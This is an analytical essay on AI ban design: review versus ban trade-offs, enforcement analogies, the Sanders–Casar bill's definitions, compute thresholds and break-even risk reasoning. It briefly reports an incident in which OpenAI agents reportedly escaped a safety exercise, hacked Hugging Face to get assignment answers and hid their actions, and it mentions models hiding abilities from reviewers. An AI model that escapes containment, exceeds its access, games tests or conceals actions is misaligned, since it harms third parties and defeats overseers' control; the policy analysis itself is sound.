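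The result is very different if "dangerous" means a one in 1,000 chance of the same catastrophe. The expected harm from each dangerous project is then $100 billion, and review is better than a ban if the reviewer misses fewer than 7% of dangerous projects. Legislators who use the inequality must still judge how likely a catastrophe is, but the accuracy of the review can matter as much as the size of the danger, and testers can measure accuracy more easily.

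The inequality also assumes that everyone obeys the ban. Suppose instead that a fifth of the dangerous projects go ahead in secret or abroad, but that every developer would apply for review because approval is possible. In the first example, 20% of the dangerous projects then go ahead under the ban and 30% under the review, so *H* has to exceed 72 times *B* for the ban to be better. If as many dangerous projects evade the ban as the reviewer would mistakenly approve, the ban's only remaining advantage is that it saves the cost of the reviews.

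### Violations that a neighbour can see

How many projects evade a ban depends partly on how easy they are to spot. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) used ease of detection to explain why governments often restrict an activity when most economists would rather tax it. One of their examples is Sunday alcohol sales. A Sunday tax would let people who badly want a drink pay extra for it, but shopkeepers could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to audit the accounts to catch them. If Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any neighbour who sees customers going in can call the police.

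In one model, an inspector pursues a case only if the reward for a conviction exceeds the cost of getting one. Suppose it costs $4,000 to prove a violation in court. Unpaid tax costs another $8,000 to discover, while anyone can see a breach of the ban for free.

| Value of a conviction to the inspector | Sunday tax | Sunday ban |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Enforceable, and the better policy | Enforceable |
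| $10,000 | Nobody looks for violations | Enforceable |
| $3,000 | Nobody looks for violations | Nobody brings a case |

The tax is better in the first row because it allows the most valuable sales to continue. In the second row, the ban is better even though it stops those sales too, because nobody would pay the tax. A government could try to enforce the tax by raising the reward, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that this would tempt inspectors to bring cases against innocent people.

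A probability cap resembles the tax in that violations are hard to see. An engineer who learns that colleagues are training a banned system can report them, but an engineer at a company with a permit can't easily tell that its system's risk is ten in a million when the safety case puts it below one in a million. A competitor or chip supplier would find it even harder.

But the argument only works for a ban on something visible, and unlike an open shop, a forbidden training run may look like any other from outside the data centre. If inspectors have to test the finished model to find out whether the ban covers it, the ban could cost nearly as much to enforce as the cap. People also look for ways round simple limits. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that when Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

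### The 150-kiloton limit

Governments have tried both a limit and a ban on nuclear tests. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each government estimated the size of the other's underground tests from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the rock. The ground under the American test site in Nevada absorbed more of the waves' energy than the ground under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet test could get an estimate two or three times too high.

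In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, while many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were within the treaty's limit on explosive power. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, with a sensing cable in the ground close to the bomb. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after the two governments signed it.

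The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not come into force, forbids nuclear explosions of any size, so its monitors only have to establish that one took place. Their stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although its yield was probably less than one kiloton.

The nuclear test ban also has a measurement problem, because monitors can miss very small explosions, and the United States has accused Russia of carrying out some. But a weapons designer learns much less from a hidden test of a few tons than from one of 300 kilotons. An AI ban would have the same advantage only if the systems inspectors were most likely to miss were also the least dangerous. That may be true of a ban based on computing power, as long as small training runs can't produce the most dangerous systems.

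### Sixty-eight years of the Delaney Clause

American food law has banned some very small risks outright since 1958. The US Food and Drug Administration had allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. According to Judge Schroeder's opinion in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted the door on such chemicals "slammed shut and locked". Under the clause named after him, officials may not treat an additive as safe if they find that it causes cancer in people or animals.

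Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, argued that scientists could find out whether a substance caused cancer in animals but nobody knew how to establish a safe dose. He wanted officials to use their judgement in deciding whether a substance caused cancer, but to have no discretion to set a safe dose for one that did. Some scientists asked Congress to let officials approve tiny amounts that experts considered probably harmless, but the House committee refused. Flemming said the government would ask Congress for that power once there was a sound scientific basis for it.

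By the 1980s, scientists could estimate the risk to people from animal tests. A government panel put the lifetime cancer risk from two cosmetic dyes at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced those risks, Orange No. 17 would have caused about 0.01 cancers over their lifetimes and Red No. 19 about 27. The FDA approved both dyes in 1986, on the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as a trifle, which would have turned the ban into a probability cap.

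The consumer group Public Citizen sued. Writing for the court in *Public Citizen v. Young*, Williams (1987) agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut containing the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days would carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, nine times the risk from the worse dye. But the court concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had allowed no exceptions.

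The ban could even make cosmetics more dangerous. Because it covered only cancer, a company that couldn't use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to a dye with a one in 10 million risk of poisoning someone. As far as Williams could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress. A ban on one kind of AI system could also push developers towards a more dangerous kind that the ban doesn't cover.

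Williams still found the absolute rule understandable. Legislators were alarmed about cancer, expected to correct any mistakes themselves and saw little value in dyes, which Delaney said offered only "eye appeal". They thought *B* in the inequality was close to zero, and in that case a ban is better than even a very good reviewer.

The benefits were larger in a later dispute over food. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides caused cancer but continued to allow their residues in foods such as raisins, flour and tomato products because it considered the risk negligible. Schroeder's court overturned that decision in 1992. The court acknowledged that critics had called the clause unwise, but said that only Congress could change it.

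The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes the law's strange effects. A residue that was legal on a raw food could become illegal when a factory dried the food, because drying concentrated the pesticide even if the amount stayed the same. The ban also came to cover more residues without a vote in Congress, as chemists learned to detect a few parts per trillion. Supporters defended the ban by saying that the public didn't want carcinogenic pesticides in food, however small the risk.

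In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and allowed them where there was "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The statute gives no number, but a U.S. House committee reported that the EPA treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible, and said it expected the agency to continue doing so. After 38 years, the ban had become something close to a probability cap for pesticides. The EPA could keep an existing limit that allowed up to twice the normal lifetime risk if the pesticide protected consumers from a greater danger or prevented a serious disruption of the food supply.

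The EPA can't check a one-in-a-million risk by counting cancers, because a few extra cases would be undetectable among the roughly two million that American doctors diagnose every year. It uses animal tests and deliberately cautious assumptions, so any errors should mostly be overestimates of the risk. Assessors of frontier AI have no equivalent of the standard animal test, and they haven't agreed on which assumptions would be cautious.

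The clause still applies to colourings. In January 2025, after a petition from consumer groups, the FDA ordered an end to the use of Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow. High doses of the dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard for people but that the law required a ban anyway. Food companies have until January 15, 2027 to comply. Even when a ban leaves officials no discretion, they may not enforce it until someone makes them. The FDA had accepted the evidence about rats in 1990, when it ended the dye's use in cosmetics, but it left the approval for food in place for another 35 years.

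Flemming's case for a ban was reasonable while nobody could estimate a safe dose, but his plan for correcting it later worked badly. The FDA had usable estimates by 1986, but Congress didn't change the law for pesticides until 1996 and has never changed it for colourings. An AI ban could also outlast the reasons for it, and might then prevent medical discoveries.

### Punishing people who endangered nobody

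A company that can't use a dye loses some money, but a person who breaks a criminal ban can go to prison. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people deserve punishment only for choosing to impose risks on others without a good enough reason. They judge the risk by how large the person believes it is. On this view, a driver slightly over the alcohol limit who believes she is endangering nobody does not deserve punishment merely for breaking the rule. Neither does an engineer who trains a forbidden AI system behind safeguards that make it safe.

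The same principle would excuse some of the AI developers it is most important to stop. A developer who sincerely believes his system can't cause a catastrophe isn't choosing to impose that risk on anyone, even if the belief is foolish. Alexander and Ferzan accept this consequence because they don't think negligence deserves punishment. A legislature that mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe can't accept it so easily.

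Duff and Marshall object that over-confident people would apply exceptions to themselves, and this objection is also stronger for AI than for driving. An experienced driver can judge by thousands of earlier journeys, but the developer of a new kind of system has no such record. The engineer's safeguards may well work, but she usually can't know that before the training run. If she believes they have a one in 100 chance of failing catastrophically, even Alexander and Ferzan's principle may allow a court to punish her.

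A legislature can avoid much of the objection to punishing harmless conduct by changing the penalty. A court can order a company to stop a training run or delete a model without blaming anyone. The law could reserve prison for people who hide a forbidden run or lie to inspectors, since they have done something wrong even if the system was safe. Civil fines are less reliable, because a company that expects to earn $50 billion from a system might accept a $1 billion fine. The order to delete the model would then matter more than the fine, but it would work only if nobody had kept a copy.

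### Bans that follow experience

American antitrust law contains both bans and case-by-case review. Courts judge most agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", which requires evidence that the particular agreement harmed competition. A few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal per se, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that they did any harm. The Supreme Court has said that it treats a practice as illegal per se only after considerable experience with it.

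The inequality shows why experience matters so much. Suppose judges have seen hundreds of price-fixing agreements and concluded that 95% were harmful. With the same error rates as before (*m* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.2), the ban is the better rule even if each harmful agreement does only a seventh as much harm as each harmless one does good. Because judges have good evidence that *q* is high, they can justify the ban without an enormous *H*.

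The Court has sometimes condemned a practice without such evidence. In 1911 it banned manufacturers from setting minimum prices at which shops could sell their products. Economists later argued that minimum prices can help customers, because without them a shop may stop paying for trained staff if people ask for its advice and then buy from a discounter. In *Leegin* (2007), a maker of leather accessories had stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold its goods at a discount. The Court voted five to four to end the 96-year-old ban and told judges to assess minimum-price agreements under the rule of reason.

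Opponents of an AI ban can argue that legislators would be repeating the mistake of 1911. Nobody has experience with the systems the ban would cover, so nobody knows what share of them would be dangerous. A review would at least produce some evidence.

The main reply is that antitrust courts can wait for evidence. A cartel may overcharge its customers for years, but a court can then stop it and make it pay three times the damage. A legislature that waited for experience of extinction could never act in time, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. If it bans too much, it can repeal the ban.

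That reply is only partly persuasive. Repealing a ban can't help the people who died because it delayed a cure, and the Delaney Clause and the 1911 rule both lasted for decades after critics had explained their flaws. If the impossibility of learning from extinction were enough to justify a ban, it would also justify banning any experiment that someone could imagine destroying the world. Legislators need some reason to think that *q* is more than negligible, even if nobody can say exactly how large it is.

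Legislators can get direct evidence about *m*, the share of dangerous systems that reviewers miss, without waiting for a catastrophe. A regulator could have one team secretly train dangerous abilities into 50 of 100 test models and ask its reviewers to find them. If the reviewers missed 15 of the 50, legislators would know that even this simplified review let through about three dangerous systems in ten. If the reviewers found all 50, the regulator could say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 6% of models like these. They might still do worse with a more capable system that was hiding its abilities on its own.

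## What conduct would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

A ban on superintelligence has to describe it well enough for an inspector to recognise a violation. This is harder than describing drunk driving, because nobody has yet built AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive domains. So drafters have to pick some sign that a developer is building it or getting close. The table gives an invented clause for each kind of sign.

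| Trigger | Invented clause | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Build no AI system that could disempower humanity | Whether the system could defeat human attempts to stop it |
| Capability | Build no AI system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks | How the system and people score on the same tests |
| Input | Train no AI system with more than 10^24 operations | How many chips the developer used, and for how long |
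| Activity | Let no AI system carry out AI research | What work the developer's AI systems did |

The outcome clause refers to the danger itself, so it would fit the law's purpose almost perfectly if anyone could apply it. An inspector could apply the input clause by counting chips, but the number of operations is only loosely related to what a system might do.

Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill combines outcome, capability and input triggers, but one of its sponsors now wants a shorter bill focused on an activity.

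### Could it disempower humanity?

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) objects that such a law could be applied only after the harm had happened, when no one would be left to enforce it.

A ban on AI that could cause human extinction can apply before any extinction occurs, just as a court can find that a gun could kill someone before anyone fires it. But the court knows what guns do because other guns have killed people, whereas the prosecutor here would have to prove that an AI system that had never tried to take control would succeed if it tried. Much of the evidence would be about armies, power grids and how easily people can be bribed, and experts would disagree about nearly all of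 it.

The court would also have to interpret "could". If a one-in-a-billion chance is enough, the clause may cover a large share of existing AI, but if a takeover has to be more likely than not to succeed, the clause doesn't cover a system with a one-in-ten chance. The court would have to choose a probability somewhere in between and then estimate whether the system's chance exceeds it, so a ban defined by outcome is in effect a probability cap that doesn't specify the probability.

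Hernandez would instead ban specific precursors, such as AI that can copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. Her model is nuclear arms control, which relies on quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Those figures come from physics and are roughly the amounts that might be enough for one bomb. International inspectors try to detect when that much material goes missing. Nobody knows how much deception or self-copying would be equivalent.

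Hernandez wants the ban worded precisely because company lawyers look for gaps. Multinationals, for example, keep their tax arrangements barely legal and, by her rough estimate, achieve 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. A ban on superintelligence that developers could avoid to the same extent would be worth little.

When Hernandez posted the argument on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that most proposals already limit computing power, for example by forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips. Hernandez conceded that the original claim was too broad and applied more to campaigners than to drafters. Another reader thought campaigners could reasonably leave the details to the statute, as they did with the American ban on assault weapons. Hernandez agreed that slogans can leave out the details, but said campaigners still need an answer when a lawmaker asks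 what exactly to forbid.

The assault weapons ban also suggests that a precise ban can target the wrong things. It listed particular models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds. Another commenter complained that many of the listed features only made a rifle look military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

A lawyer in Tokyo defended vague wording. The lawyer said Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its rules vague, publishes answers to companies' questions and punishes anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI regulator with similar powers could stop a developer who found a gap in the definition. Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Vague wording would also be a poor basis for prison sentences, since a criminal court has to establish what the law forbade when the defendant acted.

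Other readers suggested ways to make a broad definition workable. A legislature could start with a definition it knows is too broad and narrow it as researchers learn which systems are harmless. Or it could forbid everything except systems that are verifiably incapable of becoming dangerous, such as a model trained only on protein structures. A critic answered that, by this logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. But a regulator can exempt whole classes at once. Nothing built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon, because there were none in 1925. An AI regulator could exempt every model released before a certain date, although some old models might become more dangerous with new tools. Inspectors would then mostly check whether a system was on the list of exemptions, and developers of new but harmless systems would have to wait until the regulator added their systems to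 it.

### Better than whom, and at what?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it on September 23.

The summary that Sanders and Casar published with the announcement covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This was already inconsistent with a statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, about systems that "surpass" human intelligence. The bill they introduced covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

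The change matters a great deal for a system that is about as good as people. Suppose inspectors give such a system 100 cognitive tasks and compare its results with those of two groups.

| Compared with | Tasks on which the system matches or beats people | Tasks on which it beats people |
|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 90 | 80 |
| Professionals in each field | 75 | 35 |

The September 3 wording would probably cover this system whether the law compares it with average adults or with professionals. The later wording covers it only if the comparison is with average adults. The developer could also dispute the list of tasks. If 40 of the 100 tasks involve programming, a system that is excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else scores much higher than it would if only five did.

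An inspector can run such tests, which is a big improvement on predicting a takeover. But a capability ban covers a system that outperforms people at most tasks even if its developer keeps it under perfect control, and it doesn't cover one that is superhuman at hacking and virology but worse than people at 60 other tasks. The bill's second definition could cover that system, because it forbids AI that is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, but this definition has the same problems as an outcome-defined ban.

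### Traits that today's models already have

The bill also forbids systems that are not yet superintelligent. The fullest account of this part comes from a critic, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a term that covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and the ban on deployment includes internal use by the system's developer.

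The first trait on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Casar also mentioned an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A legislature may have good reasons to ban precursors that are harmless in themselves, but these descriptions are broad. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans. In 2022 a small drug-discovery company reported that its software, normally used to avoid toxic molecules, had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal ones in under six hours after researchers reversed its goal. That software could help design chemical weapons, but it isn't a step toward superintelligence.

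The sponsors seem to accept that the list covers current models. Reason points out that their press release described today's AI as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders' announcement also referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A supporter can reasonably say the bill should stop models like these, but it would then ban today's leading AI, which is much broader than its title suggests.

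The bill's wording matters more because the penalties are severe. People who violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. One of Hernandez's worries about fines was that companies could treat them as a cost of doing business, which no company could do with these penalties.

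Reason objects that the criminal penalties also reach reckless violations. In American law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. A developer might therefore be guilty without wanting its model to have a forbidden trait. Punishing recklessness makes sense because a law that required intent would excuse any developer who claimed to be surprised by what its model could do. But a jury would have to decide how likely the trait was to appear and whether the developer knew of the risk. This is another judgement of probability that a ban would require, although it is easier than judging the chance of a catastrophe, because the developer may have tested smaller versions of the model and the jury can see what the finished model does.

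Courts might find the phrase "could lead to" too vague, especially if the six traits are only examples. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough. The Court found this too vague, but it did not object to most laws that ask juries to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor who relied on a listed trait would have a stronger case than one who argued that some other ability could lead to superintelligence.

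### Operations, chips and buildings

The bill bases its temporary pause on an input, the amount of computation used in training. Developers would have to stop work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

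The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses a threshold of 10^26 to decide which systems must go through a federal testing programme. An error in a testing threshold need not do much damage, but an error in the Sanders and Casar threshold would stop harmless projects or let dangerous ones continue.

The most detailed proposal for a ban based on inputs is a draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Developers could add at most 10^23 operations of further training to an existing model. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22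 and 10^24 operations, and countries would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips from 2022.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need about three days. Because nobody could quickly break the limit on a small cluster, inspectors can concentrate on large ones, which use a lot of electricity and contain chips from only a few manufacturers.

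The limit still covers some harmless projects. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took just over 10^24 operations to train in 2024. It can't hold a conversation, but its developer would have needed an exemption under MIRI's draft.

Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new AI data centres. The moratorium would also cover upgrades and would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill's findings include calls by AI researchers for a pause on training and a prohibition on superintelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

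The moratorium would be the easiest of these proposals to enforce, because inspectors could find most violations in satellite photographs and neighbours would notice the construction. But it has the weakest connection to superintelligence. It would limit how fast the whole industry can grow, blocking even a new data centre for customer-service chatbots. A developer could still train a more powerful system in an existing data centre, and one is enough for a dangerous training run.

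### A limit that wears out

How long a compute limit stays useful depends on how fast training algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how much more a developer could do with the same number of operations if each rate continued.

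| Computation needed halves every | Gain after two years | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 8 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 28 times | 4,100 times |

On the middle estimate, a legal training run of 10^24 operations five years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train today. The latter figure is well above even the Hawley and Blumenthal threshold.

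Models from 2025 suggest that this is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a small model called Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its main training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, calculated from its size and the amount of text it learned from. That is roughly a thirtieth as many as GPT-4 and would have been under MIRI's limit. In Alibaba's tests, the model easily beat GPT-4o, a later and stronger version of GPT-4, at competition mathematics and programming.

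Part of that gain came from larger models, because Alibaba trained its small models partly on their outputs. The largest took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and MIRI's draft would have forbidden that training run. The gains might therefore slow if the agreement stopped anyone from training large models. But large models already exist, and developers could keep training small ones on their outputs.

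There is better evidence that a strict limit would weaken more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the previous decade's improvements on small models and found that they explained only a small part of the total gain. Most of the gain came from improvements that help more as models get bigger, such as the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been much slower than people had assumed. If that pattern continues, the table overstates how fast a limit of 10^24 would weaken and is more accurate for a limit of 10^26. But the study did not cover newer methods such as learning from a larger model's outputs.

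AI systems could make the problem worse by speeding up the research. According to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR did not measure how much computation the models needed. But if the time it takes for the needed computation to halve also fell from eight months to four, it would shrink by a factor of 33,000 over five years instead of 180.

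MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms and let the agreement's governing body tighten the compute limits. Tighter limits would be harder to enforce. To offset a 180-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the body would have to lower the limit to about 5.6 × 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in ten days. A cluster too small to require registration could then break the limit, so countries would have to track chips in ordinary offices and university laboratories. The compute limit would lose much of its main advantage, which is that inspectors only have to watch a few large buildings.

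### Stopping the research

A ban on an activity targets a way developers might reach superintelligence. The most common target is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Casar posted "Ban RSI" in November 2026 and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but according to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

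The bill lists the *capacity* to automate AI research, and a ban on that capacity covers a model even if its owner only uses it to answer customers' emails. A ban on the activity would permit the model but forbid the owner from using it to develop its successor. To enforce this, an inspector would check the logs to see which systems wrote the training code, chose the experiments and interpreted the results.

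A ban on AI that improves AI is hard to define because automation comes in degrees. In 2016, Google researchers had a neural network design other neural networks, and it tried 12,800 designs on 800 chips. A literal ban would have covered that experiment, which endangered no one. Today an engineer may ask a model to find a bug, suggest ten experiments or run a whole project overnight. Wherever legislators set the limit, an inspector will have to work out whether the engineer or the model made the decisions, using records written mostly by the company.

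A ban could restrict which models companies use to automate AI research. Under the delay that Lifland and colleagues proposed, a company may automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An inspector can check when a model finished training much more easily than how much of the research is automated. But the rule would also slow down safety research, and it would not stop human researchers from designing a dangerous system themselves.

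MIRI's restrictions on algorithmic research cover work done by humans, which is harder to monitor than a training run. A training run needs thousands of chips, but a few people with a whiteboard can come up with a better algorithm, so inspectors would have to depend on interviews and whistleblowers. They would also have to decide whether a method that halves a chatbot's electricity bill counts as a step towards superintelligence, which it might well be.

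### Can a law ban something that doesn't exist?

Legislatures have outlawed things that didn't yet exist, which critics of a ban argue is impossible. Britain made human reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison, although nobody had cloned a person.

The better version of the objection is that drafters have no example of superintelligence to study. If they describe superintelligence itself, nobody can tell when the law applies, and if they instead describe the steps that might lead to it, they will guess wrong about many of them. Reason's complaint that the Sanders and Casar bill covers today's models is an example of this problem. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praising the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but calling for "a more measured approach".

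British cloning law ran into the same difficulty. A 1990 Act regulated research on human embryos and defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Then scientists cloned Dolly the sheep by a method that involved no fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, and human cloning briefly seemed legal. Within three weeks Parliament passed a new law that made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". In 2003 the country's highest court decided that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos after all, because Parliament had clearly meant to regulate all human embryos.

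The 2001 law worked because every human clone would have to develop in a womb, whatever method scientists used to make the embryo. Doctors already knew what it meant to place an embryo in a woman, so the law did not have to define a clone. Supporters of an AI ban need to find a similar step that every developer would have to take. A very large training run is the best candidate so far, but algorithms are improving, so developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence without one.

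In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors propose overlapping bans on superintelligence itself, AI that can break out of its computing environment, and AI that improves other AI. They would also add a licensing system that uses compute thresholds. No single definition has to be perfect, because a system that falls outside one ban may fall under another. For example, a developer who disputes that its system is superintelligent may still be unable to rebut evidence that it escaped from a test.

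Overlapping bans catch more dangerous systems, but they also stop more safe ones. Suppose a law has four triggers, each of which misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly catches 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous system in 625 escapes all four, but the law also stops 34% of safe systems. In practice the mistakes won't be independent. A developer who trains a small model in secret avoids the compute threshold, the capability tests and the inspection of research logs all at once, so the share of dangerous systems that escape could be much higher than one in 625.

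## When does a risk that cannot be quantified justify a ban?

Even if a legislature can define the conduct it wants to ban, it still needs a reason to ban it. If everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe, a simple calculation could provide that reason. The decision is harder when nobody can reliably estimate a system's risk. Whether a ban is justified then depends on how much people do know about the risk.

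The evidence about a risk may support a single number, such as how often a type of generator fails to start. It may support only a range, with no good reason to prefer one figure inside it to another, or it may support neither. Economists call this last state Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the middle state "bounded" uncertainty and notes that there are no sharp lines between the three. A range from 1.99% to 2% is almost a single number, while a range from 1% to 99% gives almost no information. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

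Experts' estimates of the existential risk from AI run from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, but some of those experts may be wrong. A regulator would have to discard the estimates that nobody can defend with evidence. The remaining estimates for a particular system might still differ by a factor of 1,000, from something like 0.01% to 10% a year.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a system would bring $1 trillion of benefits in a year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected loss from running the system is *p* × $100 trillion. This equals the benefit when

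*p* = benefit ÷ loss = $1 trillion ÷ $100 trillion = 1%

This is the break-even probability. If the risk is below 1%, running the system is worthwhile on average, and if it is above 1%, it isn't. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out that year's benefit, the break-even probability falls very slightly, to 0.99%.)

A legislature doesn't always need a single estimate of the risk to apply the break-even test. If the break-even probability were 1% and the evidence put the risk between 2% and 10%, a ban would be justified wherever in that range the true figure lay. A range can also show that a ban would be a mistake, as in Sunstein's example of a technology that costs society $500 million and has benefits somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion.

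Anyone justifying a ban in this way therefore has to show that the bottom of the range is above the break-even probability, while a developer complying with a cap has to show that the top of the range is below the cap. The table applies both tests to four ranges, with a break-even probability of 1% and a cap of one in a million.

| Range for the yearly risk | Is a ban justified? | Has the developer shown that it meets the cap? |
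|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | Yes | No |
| 0.01% to 10% | Not shown | No |
| 0.01% to 0.5% | No | No |
| One in 100 million to one in 2 million | No | Yes |

In the second row, neither side can make its case. The supporters of a ban can't rule out a risk of 0.01%, which would make the system well worth running. The developer can't show that the system meets the cap, since even its most favourable figure is 100 times too high. The system can therefore run if the law requires the government to justify a ban, but not if the law sets a cap. On this evidence the cap is more restrictive, although people often think of it as the milder option.

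In the third row, the cap stops a system even though it is clearly worth running, because a cap of one in a million is 10,000 times stricter than the break-even probability. With a loss of $100 trillion, that cap would be the right limit for a system that brought in only $100 million a year.

A legislature might still want such a strict cap if it thought $100 trillion was far too low a figure for the loss from human extinction. If it counted future generations and put the loss at $20,000 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.005%. The whole range from 0.01% to 10% would then be above the break-even probability, so a ban would be justified even if no one had learned anything new about AI. If the system instead brought benefits of $15 trillion a year and the loss stayed at $100 trillion, the break-even probability would be 15%. That is above the whole range, so letting the system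 run would be justified.

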